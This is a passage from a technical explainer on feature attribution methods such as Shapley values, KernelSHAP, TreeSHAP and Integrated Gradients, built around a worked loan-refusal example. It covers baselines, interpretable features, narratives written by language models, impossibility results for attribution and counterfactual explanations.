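A drop of 9 points could be correct for a different model. Suppose income alone gave 31%, the debt ratio alone 29%, and both together 40%. The Shapley values would again be 11 and 9, and the applicant would receive the same explanation, but replacing the debt ratio would lower the average prediction by exactly 9 points. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the two Shapley values whether the features act separately or in combination.

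The effect of a particular change is even harder to infer. If the trees test only whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.40, reducing it from 0.45 to 0.42 changes nothing, while reducing it to 0.39 might lower the risk by far more than 9 points. *Shapley Values* warns that a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. The value also does not measure how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without the feature. An applicant who wants to know the effect of paying off a debt needs the bank to run the model on the new figures.

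These misreadings appear in published applied papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, reports that some papers have described an attribution as the change that a one-unit increase in the feature would produce, and that others have treated it as evidence of what causes the real-world outcome.

### Avoiding 2^d coalitions

An exact Shapley value requires the value of every coalition. Each feature is in or out of a coalition, so d features form 2^d coalitions, which is 4 for two features, about a million for 20, and more than a quadrillion for 50. The analyst must also run the model many times for each coalition, once for every set of borrowed values. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally infeasible above about 20 features.

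The simplest solution is to sample. The analyst draws a random order of the features and another person's record, switches that record's features to the applicant's values one by one in that order, and notes how much the prediction changes at each step. Averaging each feature's changes over many runs gives an estimate with no systematic error, but halving its typical error takes four times as many runs.

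KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the Shapley values at once by modifying LIME's regression. It removes the penalty on long explanations and replaces LIME's distance-based weight with

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the linear model to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. In the loan example, the regression must find two numbers that add up to 20 and are as close as possible to 6 and 4. It raises each by 5 and returns 11 and 9, where LIME gave 12.7 and 10.7.

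Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression gives exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition. In practice, the software samples a few thousand. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, KernelSHAP reached similar accuracy to the older sampling method with fewer runs of the model. It can still be slow, since explaining one applicant with 2,000 coalitions and 100 borrowed records takes 200,000 predictions. When an explanation is needed within milliseconds, a company can train a second model to output the attributions directly, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did, although this adds another source of error.

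TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. A path through a tree of depth six tests at most six features, and no other feature affects whether a case reaches the leaf at the end of that path. The algorithm goes down each tree once and tracks the share of all coalitions that would follow each branch, without listing the coalitions. Because Shapley values are additive, it then adds up the results from all the trees. The number of steps is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this product is about 2.3 million, however many features the model has. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used this speed to explain every prediction in three medical datasets, then combined the explanations to describe each model's overall behavior.

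For a linear model, an analyst who treats the features as independent can calculate Shapley values without an algorithm. Each one is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. On the log-odds scale, these match the contributions that the analyst can read off the bank's original formula, so the Shapley value agrees with the obvious answer where one exists.

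The free Python package shap includes both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. In the first half of 2025, when version 0.47.2 was the latest, ClickHouse's *shap* page showed 7.5 million downloads in one month and 301 million in total. These figures show that shap is a standard tool, but not how many people read its output, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. The package is still under active development, with Lundberg's *shap 0.51.0* (2026) released in March 2026. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for a fraud-detection company, call Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution.

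### Integrated Gradients

Images have too many features for most of these methods. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and revealing them one at a time in a single order would take 10,000 runs of the model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, a method that typically needs 20 to 300 runs.

The method uses gradients, which neural-network software already computes during training. The gradient for a feature is how quickly the output changes as that feature increases slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Suppose a model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, x is responsible for the entire change in output, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

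Integrated Gradients collects slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. It moves every feature along a straight line at the same relative pace, averages the slope for each feature over the journey, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature traveled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way from x′ to x. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, as both go from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. Each feature therefore gets 1/2, and together they account for the whole change in the output.

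The attributions always add up to the difference in the output, because the total change along a path is the sum of the changes due to each feature. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the difference, and to use more points if they do not.

Integrated Gradients also rests on axioms. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues construct a pair of such networks for which two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different answers. A feature that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero. Changing a feature's units does not change the attributions either. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives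 the example of adapting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Other paths from the baseline to the input would also give attributions that add up, but the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

Averaging over several paths also satisfies these axioms, so they do not single out one method overall. Shapley values with a fixed baseline average over paths that each change one feature at a time, and they can disagree with Integrated Gradients. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, $100,000 based on income and $300,000 based on collateral, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated Gradients credits the whole $100,000 to the income limit, because that limit is the smaller one at every point along the line. Shapley values give each limit $50,000, because neither would produce a loan without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who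 devised an abstract version of this case, concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

Integrated Gradients has helped developers find faults. In a chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, and they traced this to a flaw in the network's design. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require, the attributions showed that the name "charles" was acting as a sign of a yes-or-no question. But the method does not work for the bank's boosted trees, because a tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one, which leaves no useful slopes to average.

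### How the baseline changes the answer

All the loan attributions so far compare the applicant with all other applicants. Suppose that the analyst instead compares the applicant only with people who also earn $48,000, and that their debt ratios are spread like everyone else's. The average risk in this group is 26%. Knowing the applicant's income doesn't change this estimate, because everyone in the group has the same income, but knowing the debt ratio raises it to 40%. Income now gets 0 points and the debt ratio gets 14, so the main reason for the refusal switches from income to debt.

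*Shapley Values* shows the same effect with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. The model gave one male a 21% chance of being female, against an average of 51%. Bill length made the largest contribution when the comparison group included all penguins. When the group included only penguins of the same species, body weight explained the low probability, because a penguin that isn't heavy overall can still be heavy for its species.

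Integrated Gradients usually compares the input with a single baseline. In the example that multiplies two features, Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This changes the attributions from 1/2 each to 0 and 1, because only the second feature now differs from the baseline.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. But the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel that is already black gets zero attribution however much the network relies on it. An explanation of why a network recognized a black cat could therefore omit most of the cat's pixels. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching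 from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions. For a loan, a baseline of zeros would be an applicant with no income and no debts, and few refused applicants would have that comparison in mind.

Averaging over many real baselines avoids dependence on any single one. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, does this, as do the borrowed records in the loan example. Someone still has to choose which group the baselines come from. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in absent features. The versions use sources such as fixed values, random values, real records and cases with a particular model output.

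Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions should depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. This is a good defense of the mathematics, and an analyst who knows which comparison the applicant has in mind can choose a matching baseline. But the software needs a baseline before anyone has asked a question, and readers have to guess which one was used if the explanation doesn't state it.

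### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey extend this argument to attribution methods in general. They trace many disagreements between methods to five choices, which users seldom see:

| Choice | Question it settles | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP |
| Reference | With what does the method compare the case? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
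| Path | By what route do the features change from the reference to the case? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through a network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

The last choice applies to methods that start from a neural network's output and work backward. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs. The total stays the same at every layer, so the final shares add up to the output. DeepLIFT similarly divides the difference between the output and a reference output. Many different sets of shares can add up to the same total, so the individual shares depend on the rule for dividing relevance at each unit.

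These choices have large effects. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. (A value of 1 means the same ranking of features, and 0 means no relationship.) Some disagreement is unavoidable, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have every property users might reasonably want. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the two methods rest on the same choices. If LIME and SHAP rank an applicant's features differently, the analyst should first check whether both methods filled in missing values the same way and used the same comparison group.

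Their remedy is a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. For the loan, the bank would report that it explained the predicted risk in percentage points, compared the applicant with all other applicants, and filled in missing values from their data without regard to the known ones. It would name the algorithm and its axioms, give the number of samples and the likely error, and test whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model. It would also list the method's known weaknesses, such as its treatment of correlated features. Most of this is too technical for a letter to an applicant, but the bank could describe the comparison group in a few words, and the choice of group affects the meaning of every attribution.

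The checklist also requires a definition of what counts as a feature. Attributions for single pixels, image patches and whole words are not directly comparable, yet the axioms apply equally well to all of them. For example, a Shapley value for one pixel satisfies the same four properties as one for income.

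## The case for making features meaningful before explaining

A readable model and a well-founded attribution both describe a prediction in terms of the model's inputs, so neither helps someone who cannot understand those inputs. If the bank told the refused applicant that "x12 = 1.5" had added 0.60 to the log-odds of default, the statement could be correct and the applicant would still learn nothing from it. Zytek and colleagues came to see models as only as interpretable as their features while introducing machine learning to experts in five fields. The experts had no training in machine learning, and confusion about the features was a major obstacle in every field.

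### Five projects

The most detailed evidence comes from child welfare. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear regression with 461 features estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and the staff see the result as a score from 1 to 20. The researchers added a table of each feature's SHAP value.

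Across 73 case reviews, 13 screeners marked this table as helpful 92% of the time. Their confusion came mostly from the features in it. One entry read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no age bands, so a band could contribute heavily while the number did not. The model also lowered the predicted risk when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one screener could not imagine why that would protect a child. In response, the researchers merged the age bands, showed only ten features by default, and reworded entries such as "child has siblings: False" to "child does not have siblings".

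This case is a good test because it already used the first two approaches, a linear model and Shapley values, and the screeners were still confused. The evidence is limited, though, because the study relied on artificial records and the screeners' own opinions, and it did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

In online education, the team built models that predict how engaged students are, using features such as problem-set grades, hours of video watched and posts in discussion forums. Instructors found these less useful than broader ideas such as "participation", which combine several measurements. They also needed to know exactly how the analysts had calculated each one.

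In cybersecurity, the model was used to detect infected computers. Some malware generates a long list of web addresses and tries each one until it reaches the attacker, who has generated the same list and registered one of the addresses. The features summarized this activity with measures such as the number of failed requests or the randomness of the addresses. Security analysts preferred the original log entries because their next step was to investigate particular addresses, which the summaries left out.

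The surgery project predicted complications after heart operations at a children's hospital. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *VBridge* that the model condensed each vital sign into statistics such as the standard deviation or the slope of a fitted line, which the software labeled "SD" and "Trend". Clinicians could not easily judge what a high Trend in heart rate meant for a patient. All six clinicians who took part wanted to see normal ranges beside such values and to check the original records. One said finding those records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes.

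Finally, the team built a tool for satellite operators that marked unusual periods in sensor signals. The software filled gaps in the measurements with estimates, a step called imputation. The charts showed estimated and measured values in the same way, so the operators could not tell them apart.

All five accounts come from overlapping groups of researchers, and they are reports of experience more than controlled tests. They mainly concern professionals who use predictions in their work, and none of the projects studied people in the position of the loan applicant, who probably know even less about the bank's features.

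### What makes a feature interpretable

To see how other researchers used the term "interpretable features", Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mentioned machine learning and either that term or a similar one. They found 106 papers, of which 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only 18 of those gave a concrete definition. Seven papers counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or designed it or one like it, a standard that every feature in the child welfare model would meet. Only one paper measured interpretability by testing people, who had to calculate a feature's value from its definition. The search would have missed papers that studied the same problem under another name, but it suggests that researchers often used the term without saying what they meant.

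Zytek and colleagues propose ten more specific properties. Three of them concern the model: a feature can be predictive of the outcome, compatible with the model's input format, and "model-ready", meaning in the exact form that the developers used for training. The other seven concern the reader:

| Property | Requirement | Loan example that meets it | Loan example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
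| Readable | The reader knows the words or codes | Debt ratio | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to the reader | "No late payments" | "Has late payments: FALSE" |
| Understandable | The reader can reason about the quantity | Income in dollars | Logarithm of income |
| Meaningful | The reader has grounds to link it to the outcome | Late payments | Missing date of birth |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into a familiar idea | Repayment record | A single repayment date |
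| Trackable | The reader can find the data behind it | Late payments, with their dates | A bare count of late payments |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it | Debt payments divided by pay | "Debt trend", with no formula |

Some properties require others, so a human-worded feature is always readable and a simulatable one is always trackable. But a feature can have one property and lack a similar-sounding one. For example, the parents' missing dates of birth were understandable to the screeners but not meaningful, since nobody could see how this information related to a child's safety.

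Different readers need features with different properties. Developers and theorists want to see features in the form the model uses, because they are trying to improve or understand the model. Professionals who make decisions, and the people affected by them, usually need features that describe the world in their own terms. People who review a model's ethics may need either form, depending on their training and their question. Needs also vary within a group. The child welfare screeners needed natural wording and features that plausibly bore on risk, while the clinicians needed to trace each number back to the patient's records. A refused loan applicant probably needs both, because someone who wants to dispute a count of three late payments has to know which payments were counted.

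### From model inputs back to readable features

Analysts routinely transform features to suit a model, and Zytek and colleagues argue that transforming them back into a meaningful form is just as essential. Suppose the bank standardizes the applicant's debt ratio of 0.45, because many models train better when all features are on a similar scale. It subtracts the average of 0.30 and divides by the standard deviation, say 0.10, so the model now receives a value of 1.5. The model's weight on the feature changes from 4 to 0.4, and the feature's contribution to the log-odds remains 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60.

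To explain the prediction, the software reverses these steps. It multiplies 1.5 by 0.10 and adds 0.30 to recover the ratio of 0.45, then attaches the monthly debt payments and pay behind it. The explanation can now read:

> Your debt payments of $1,800 take up 45% of your monthly pay, compared with 30% for the average applicant. This raised your odds of default by about 80%.

The contribution is still 0.60, because the software has changed only the units and the wording.

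Explanations should label imputed values. If the credit report had left out the debt payments, the bank might have filled in the average ratio of 0.30, which standardizes to zero and contributes nothing. Telling the applicant "your debt ratio of 0.30 had no effect" would present the bank's guess as a fact about the applicant. The bank should explain that the figure was missing and that it assumed the average.

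Reversing one-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, takes more care. Suppose that the bank sorts debt ratios into three bands and gives each band its own column. The model's weights are −0.5 for ratios below 0.20, zero for the middle band and +0.7 for ratios above 0.40, and the bands contain 30%, 50% and 20% of applicants. Compared with the average applicant, this applicant gets two separate contributions:

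- "Ratio below 0.20: FALSE" contributes −0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.15.
- "Ratio above 0.40: TRUE" contributes 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = +0.56.

Both entries express the same fact, so the software can add them and report that a debt ratio above 0.40 contributed +0.71. The researchers in the child welfare project merged their columns this way.

The sum is exact here because the model is additive. In other models, it matters whether the analyst combines the columns before or after computing Shapley values. Suppose 9 points of risk appear only when two of the columns and income are all known. Shapley values give 3 points to each, so the two columns add up to 6. If the analyst combines the columns into a single feature first, that feature splits the 9 points equally with income and gets 4.5. Both figures are valid, so an explanation should state which procedure was used.

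Other transformations reduce the number of features or make their categories more natural. The child welfare screeners preferred age bands that matched stages of development, such as infant and toddler, to numerical age alone. Separate counts of reports of physical, sexual and emotional abuse can become one total. In a forestry example from Zytek and colleagues, three measurements of sunlight at different times of day become a single "light level". The purpose of grouping features here is to give the reader a few familiar quantities, though analysts sometimes also do it to deal with correlation.

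### How ordinary encoding choices change importance

The choice of representation can also change how important a feature appears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two datasets of Virginia residents. The first has 46,144 people and eight features, and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second has 25,524 people and 16 features, and is used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. Both tasks used XGBoost, a boosted-tree method.

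In one set of experiments, the researchers sorted ages into bands, retrained the model and calculated new SHAP values. With fewer bands, age became less important on average. In the income data, its rank among the features changed by up to 20 places for some people. There are only eight features, so the ranking evidently counts yes-or-no columns separately, and a change of 20 places is less dramatic than it sounds. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places.

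Despite these changes, each explanation could be correct about its own model. A model given only whether someone is under or over 50 has less information about age than one given the exact number, and it may actually rely on age less.

In the other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the data they gave the explanation software. For one person in the income data, age fell from first to fifth in importance when the researchers replaced exact ages with 12 bands. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero. Yet the attributions still implied the model's original decision for at least 88% of people with banded ages and at least 98% with merged racial categories. Hwang and colleagues warn that an organization could use this to make a protected feature look unimportant.

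The model had not changed, so the difference came from the software, which represented each of the 12 age bands by its median age and therefore explained the prediction for someone of a slightly different age. The problem comes from coarsening the data before calculating the attribution, so it does not affect every transformation that Zytek and colleagues recommend. Converting 1.5 back into a debt ratio of 0.45, for example, loses no information and leaves the attribution unchanged. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the exact inputs that its model received and translating the result afterwards.

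### What readable features can cost

A bank that accepts only features its staff find meaningful may lose accuracy, because it excludes patterns that nobody has thought of. Zytek and colleagues concede this and add that some of those patterns might have taught experts something new. The bank can avoid some of this loss because much of the translation happens after the prediction. It can train its model on standardized ratios and show the applicant ordinary ones without losing accuracy. But when a feature predicts well and has no readable equivalent, the bank has to choose between accuracy and readability.

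Readable labels can also hide what a model does. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and predicts a higher risk for Black defendants. If its developer reports race as part of a broad category called "socioeconomic factors", the reader cannot see the effect of race. Publishing the formula for each combined feature and giving auditors the separate contributions would solve this problem. It would not reveal every proxy, because a readable feature such as a postcode may still carry information about race.

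Readers may also prefer an explanation that misdescribes the model. The *Sibyl* study distinguishes between how well an explanation describes the world and how well it describes the model, and it found that screeners mostly wanted a good description of the world. Hiding the parents' missing dates of birth would have made the explanation easier for screeners to accept but less faithful, because the model did lower the score for that reason. Like the asthma graph in the pneumonia model, the odd entry was useful because it showed experts something to investigate. The right response to a meaningless feature is therefore to fix the model, for example by retraining it without the feature, rather than to delete the feature from the explanation.

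Interpretable features can also reduce privacy. Two papers in the review by Zytek and colleagues found that uninterpretable features may be preferable when the data are sensitive, because features that anyone can read may reveal personal information.

### Language models as authors of features and explanations

Making features readable takes time and knowledge of the field, and researchers have begun to use language models to do this. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used a language model to write ten yes-or-no features for a task. The model then answered the ten questions for every case, and a logistic regression learned a weight for each answer. In each of 15 rounds, the language model received the cases the regression had misclassified and a list of the features it did not need, and proposed replacements for the weak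 features.

One of their tests used credit data that FICO released for the 2018 competition. The final features gave an accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 65.3% for the first set. When the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified applicants directly, it scored 50.7%, no better than chance, because it labelled about four in five of them risky. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. On news articles, where the category names are self-explanatory, direct classification was more accurate than the features, at 89.7% compared with 81.3%.

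Some of the credit features are hard to understand despite their readable wording. The feature with the most weight is whether the "net fraction of revolving burden" exceeds 40. A credit officer could check this against a report, but most applicants would need the term explained. Another is how long ago the applicant's last "illegal trade" took place, a phrase that is obscure even though its words are ordinary. Yes-or-no answers also discard detail, since a burden of 41 counts the same as one of 95. And because the language model supplies every answer, its misreadings become inputs to the regression. Butler and colleagues recommend checking those answers separately, and note that they did not audit the features for proxies.

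A language model can instead write rules as code. Ordinary software then applies them, which removes this source of error. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) gave a coding model up to 100 labeled cases at a time and asked for one rule. Their program scored the rule on all the training data, gave more weight to the cases the rules so far had failed to explain, and asked for another. The resulting rule sets were short and about as accurate as those of the best traditional rule-learning method.

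Kumar and colleagues also replaced all the names in eight datasets with meaningless identifiers. With 250 training cases, the average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The difference is small, but it suggests that readable names can improve accuracy when the rule writer knows what they mean, which partly answers the worry that readability must reduce accuracy.

Other researchers keep the features as they are and use a language model to put the attributions into words. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the names, values and SHAP contributions of the most important features, and it described them in sentences. One said that a house's 2,090 square feet of living space added about $16,400 to its predicted price. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the results. When the first copy had no examples to imitate, its narratives got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only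 2.5 out of 4 for style. With five handwritten examples, style rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.1. Some of the lost marks may be due to grading errors, because the grader could not tell whether a phrase such as "the larger file size" was true without knowing the usual size. A human reader would have the same problem, which is why the clinicians in the surgery project had asked for normal ranges.

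Natural wording can also add claims that the attributions do not support. One sample narrative in *Explingo* explains a student's predicted failure partly by saying that male students tend to be more likely to fail. The SHAP value showed only that the model had lowered this student's predicted chance of passing because of his sex.

Recent systems use similar methods on a larger scale. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts that criminals use to move money. It calculates 280 SHAP values for each prediction and passes the ten largest to a language model, which must name the features behind each warning sign. Experts periodically rate the narratives. Ten features are easier to read than 280, but their contributions no longer add up to the prediction, and the many small effects left out may together outweigh a large one. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical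 system, the features mentioned in the narratives accounted for 94% of the total SHAP contributions. The narratives scored 0.79 for how easy they were to understand, compared with 0.27 for the raw values.

People also tend to like such text. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding it to explanation charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. This does not show that they understood more. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested well-written narratives of SHAP values on five tasks about energy forecasts, with language models standing in for human readers. The narratives raised confidence but did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks, and the rise in confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

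In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict incomes or students' results with help from a language model. Adding a written explanation to the model's prediction did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but it made them follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The language model that made the predictions also wrote the explanations, without using attributions, so the result applies only indirectly to narratives of SHAP values.

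## The case for asking the model a definite question instead

Clearer wording does not help when the attribution does not answer the reader's question. The refused applicant may want to know whether paying off a debt would lower the predicted risk, while an auditor may want to know whether the model responds to age at all. Some researchers argue that a general-purpose list of contributions answers neither question, even when the software calculates every number correctly. They want the bank to state its question first and then run the model on inputs that answer it.

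The central result for this view is a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, preprint 2022, published 2024). It concerns how a model behaves when one feature moves some distance from its present value.

### An attribution with the wrong sign

A model with a single feature shows the problem. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the input be x = 1, and let the baseline be spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The output at x = 1 is 0. Over the baseline, x² averages 0.75 and x averages 0, so the average output is 0.75. The only feature gets the whole difference, so its attribution is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

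The slope of f is 2x − 1, which is +1 at x = 1. Raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering x to 0.9 lowers it to −0.09. A reader who took the negative attribution to mean that increasing x would lower the output further would therefore be wrong. The attribution is correct as a comparison, because the output at x = 1 is below the average. Inputs near −1.5, where f reaches 3.75, pull that average up, but they don't affect how f behaves around 1.

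Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases are common even among very simple models. For models of the form f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard bell curve, they prove that with baselines like this one the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. With the baseline above, the figure is about 31%. The attribution is negative unless a exceeds 4, which almost never happens, so someone who ignored it and always answered "the output falls" would also be right about 69% of the time.

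### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output over the baseline. This is the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

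Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the version that accounts for the known features, but leave the proof to future work.

They also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the baseline includes some of those values. If the applicant asks about debt ratios between 0.40 and 0.50, a baseline with one past applicant whose ratio was 0.30 satisfies this assumption. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough that, whatever a model does inside the range, other models of the same type can do exactly the same there and follow different straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption, but linear models do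 not because their slope is the same everywhere. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

Bilodeau and colleagues then treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the risk near this applicant rises with the debt ratio and that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to choose between the hypotheses, including a rule that involves chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule switches to the second when that one is true. Each is the lowest value over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for any rule

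specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and a rule that always picks the second hypothesis scores 0 and 1. Guessing therefore reaches the limit, so no way of reading the attribution offers a better guarantee.

The proof builds two models that differ in the way the user cares about but get the same attribution. In a simple example, both models use only the debt ratio. Between 0.40 and 0.50, the risk rises from 30% to 50% in model A and falls from 50% to 30% in model B, so both predict 40% for an applicant at 0.45. Outside this range, each model can take whatever values make its average prediction over all applicants 20%. Completeness then requires both attributions to be +20 points. If the applicant cuts the ratio to 0.42, the risk falls to 34% under model A but rises to 46% under model B, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which model the bank has. Linearity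 extends the construction to many features, because in a sum of separate functions each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. A similar construction gives two models that behave identically near the applicant but have any two chosen attributions.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that are complete and linear. These properties are compatible, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Later papers sometimes misstate the result, as when Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a small enough change the gradient always shows whether the output responds to a feature.

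### Tests on eight datasets

A theorem about all possible models doesn't settle how well attributions perform on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 neural networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. They found the right answers by brute force, moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recording the output at 20 points.

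The researchers set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user has to say whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the test returns yes if the attribution exceeds some threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to a feature, meaning it varies more than in 80% of comparison cases, and the test uses the attribution's absolute value. They tried 40 thresholds for each combination of task, dataset and method.

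SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum, but both were often near chance. Gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input) use only the model's behavior near the input. These three methods did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was comparable to guessing.

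The tasks favor those three methods because they all involve small changes. The LIME in these experiments also made small random changes to feature values, so it came close to estimating a slope, whereas the original version removes whole words or image patches. On images, the tests involved single pixels while the SHAP software blocked out groups of pixels, so the image results provide little evidence about attributions for larger patches. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because they come from ordinary small networks and concern the kind of question a loan applicant would ask.

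### Running the model many times

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the method they used to find the right answers, which is to query the model repeatedly. To check whether a model responds to a feature, an auditor can try n random values within the range of interest and conclude that it does if any of them changes the output noticeably. This test never accuses a model that ignores the feature. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, the chance of catching a model that does respond is at least

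1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters and δ is the width of the range. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

The output of the bank's boosted trees jumps at each threshold, so no such L exists for them. But the output changes only at thresholds, so an auditor with access to the trees can answer a question about one feature exactly by trying one value in each interval between thresholds.

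### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation answers by finding another input x′ that solves

minimize distance(x, x′) subject to predicted risk at x′ ≤ 20%

where x is the applicant's present record. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes attribution, which scores the features of a fixed input, from methods that construct alternative inputs in this way. For the bank's original formula, which put this applicant's risk at 46%, simple algebra gives several answers:

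| Change | From | To | New predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 0 | 16% |
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.14 | 20% |
| Income, with the debt ratio held at 0.45 | $48,000 | $110,000 | 20% |
| Income, with monthly debt payments held at $1,800 | $48,000 | $77,000 | 20% |

Each row is a claim about the model that the bank can check by running the model once. The theorem does not undermine these claims, because nobody has to infer the model's behavior from a summary.

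The search still involves choices. To decide which change is smallest, the bank has to compare dollars with late payments, and the result depends on how it scales them. The applicant can't undo a late payment, so the first row may be useless as advice even though it is true of the model. The last two rows differ by $33,000 because income is also the denominator of the debt ratio, and a search that treats the two features as independent would report the higher figure. A bank can rule out impossible changes and add links between features, but someone has to specify them. The answer also holds only for the current model and values of the other features.

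### Features that guarantee a decision

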